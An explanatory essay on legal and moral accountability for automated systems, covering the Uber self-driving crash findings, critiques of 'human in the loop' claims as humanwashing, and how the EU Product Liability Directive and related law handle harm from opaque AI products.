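The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It named the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. It faulted Arizona for its oversight of such tests and Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

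Uber's decisions had made the driver's attention more important. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking didn't operate while Uber's computer was driving. Uber later told investigators that revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

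The driver faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to a television programme on her phone, not watching it. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

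She was less clearly a moral crumple zone than the concept's popularity suggests. Elish's definition concerns people with limited control, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The research on vigilance does not fully excuse her either, because Bainbridge put the limit for watching an uneventful display at about half an hour, and this trip had lasted about 19 minutes.

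But a more modest version of Elish's point still holds. The driver deserved some blame, and so did the people who removed the second crew member and rarely checked what the first was doing. Only the driver got a criminal record. Criminal law focuses on a person who did a particular thing at a particular moment, and the operator fits that description much more easily than a series of management decisions does.

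### Humanwashing

The reviewer is also useful as a reassurance before anything goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. A supplier uses the phrase to make a system sound safe without specifying what the human does or whether the human's involvement helps.

Part of their complaint is about the loop metaphor. In the engineering systems where the term began, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. A benefits decision goes out to the applicant and does not routinely return to anyone. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, adds that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for human involvement and that its meaning depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the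 process is keeping a safe distance.

Wilson and colleagues suggest a test for any such claim. The first question is whether the human helps to train the system or to make decisions with it. If the human helps to make decisions, the next questions are what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. The benefits office would fail this test because it has never measured how many wrong refusals its caseworkers catch.

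This is a good test of whether to believe a claim about the effect of review, so it is a partial defence against the false reassurance that Green warned about. It is a little harsh as a test of honesty, because an office that hasn't measured the effect may sincerely believe in it, and the paper presents no company that knowingly made an empty claim.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

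The main recent change to EU compensation law is the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

One of its recitals seems to address the problem Matthias raised. A manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

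Suppose a patient's insulin pump uses a learned model to set doses, and she ends up in hospital after receiving far too much insulin. She must normally prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Opacity makes the defect and the causal link very hard to prove, and the directive helps in stages.

She first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the hospital's blood tests and the pump's dose history. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction injured her during ordinary use.

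Suppose the company discloses everything and her expert still can't explain the dose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, perhaps by running the stored version of the model on her readings and showing that it recommended a safe dose.

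The rule thus deals with opacity by changing who loses the case when nobody can explain the output. The patient and the court may learn nothing about the model from the case, but manufacturers gain a reason to keep records and build models they can defend.

Foreseeability still matters because a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is what was knowable, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance if a routine test would have revealed the problem. But a patient harmed by a flaw that no available method could find may still receive no compensation.

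### Dates and national law

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A pump sold earlier generally stays under the 1985 directive that the new one replaces.

A claimant therefore has to check the national statute as well as the directive. Member states can keep existing rules that deny manufacturers the defence of undiscoverable defects, and can introduce new ones for particular types of product under certain conditions, so the same injury could lead to compensation in one country but not in another. If a member state misses the deadline, the patient can't enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. A court would have to interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the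 delay.

### The housing applicant's claim

The directive does little for the housing applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as losing rent support, or discrimination on its own. If she became clinically depressed after an eviction, she might try to claim for that, but she would have to persuade a court that a scoring system's safety includes its effects on refused applicants. Her claim would also be against the software company, because the benefits office only uses the product.

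A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped people with claims like hers. It was meant to ease the burden of proof in fault-based cases through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Bauer reports that the Commission withdrew it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and that no successor is planned.

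The applicant may have lost less by this than it appears. The proposal was not meant to cover harm from human decisions on which an AI system had only advised. Wilson and colleagues note that this exclusion gave organisations an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop. The office could have pointed to the caseworker's signature to argue that a human made the decision, and the applicant would still have faced the ordinary burden of proof.

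She can still appeal against the refusal, sue the office under national rules on public liability or discrimination, or claim under the GDPR if the office processed her data unlawfully. The GDPR allows compensation for financial loss and for distress, and an organisation that broke the rules is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. She can use these routes against the office that made the decision, which she can't do with the Product Liability Directive.

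### Harm that liability leaves in place

Liability applies after an injury, so it prevents harm only if the prospect of paying changes what a company does beforehand. Suppose a faulty dosing model would harm 1,000 patients at an average cost of €3,000, or €3 million in total. If 5 per cent of them claim and half of those succeed, the manufacturer pays €75,000. If easier proof raises the success rate to 90 per cent, it pays €135,000. A company that considered only these payouts would still not spend €200,000 to fix the model. Getting more people to claim would make a larger difference than making claims easier to win, which is a reason to let consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups.

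The defendant must also be able to pay. Bauer draws on economic research on companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. In practice, their liability is limited to the capital that claimants can reach. If the pump's manufacturer has €2 million and owes €3 million, its victims recover at most two-thirds of what they are owed. Insurance would normally cover the shortfall, but insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Product Liability Directive lets claimants pursue other liable businesses, such as an importer or the maker of a defective component, for the full amount. It also permits, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

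A benefits office can try to fill some of these gaps with a contract clause that makes its supplier pay a fixed sum when oversight fails. In Bauer's model, the sum has to exceed the loss because the office cannot prove every failure. If a wrong refusal costs €10,000 to put right and the office can prove the failure only 40 per cent of the time, the sum must be at least €25,000 to cover the loss on average. English courts may enforce such a sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the office, while Austrian courts can reduce it. The money would go to the office, so the applicant would benefit only if the office had separately promised to pay her.
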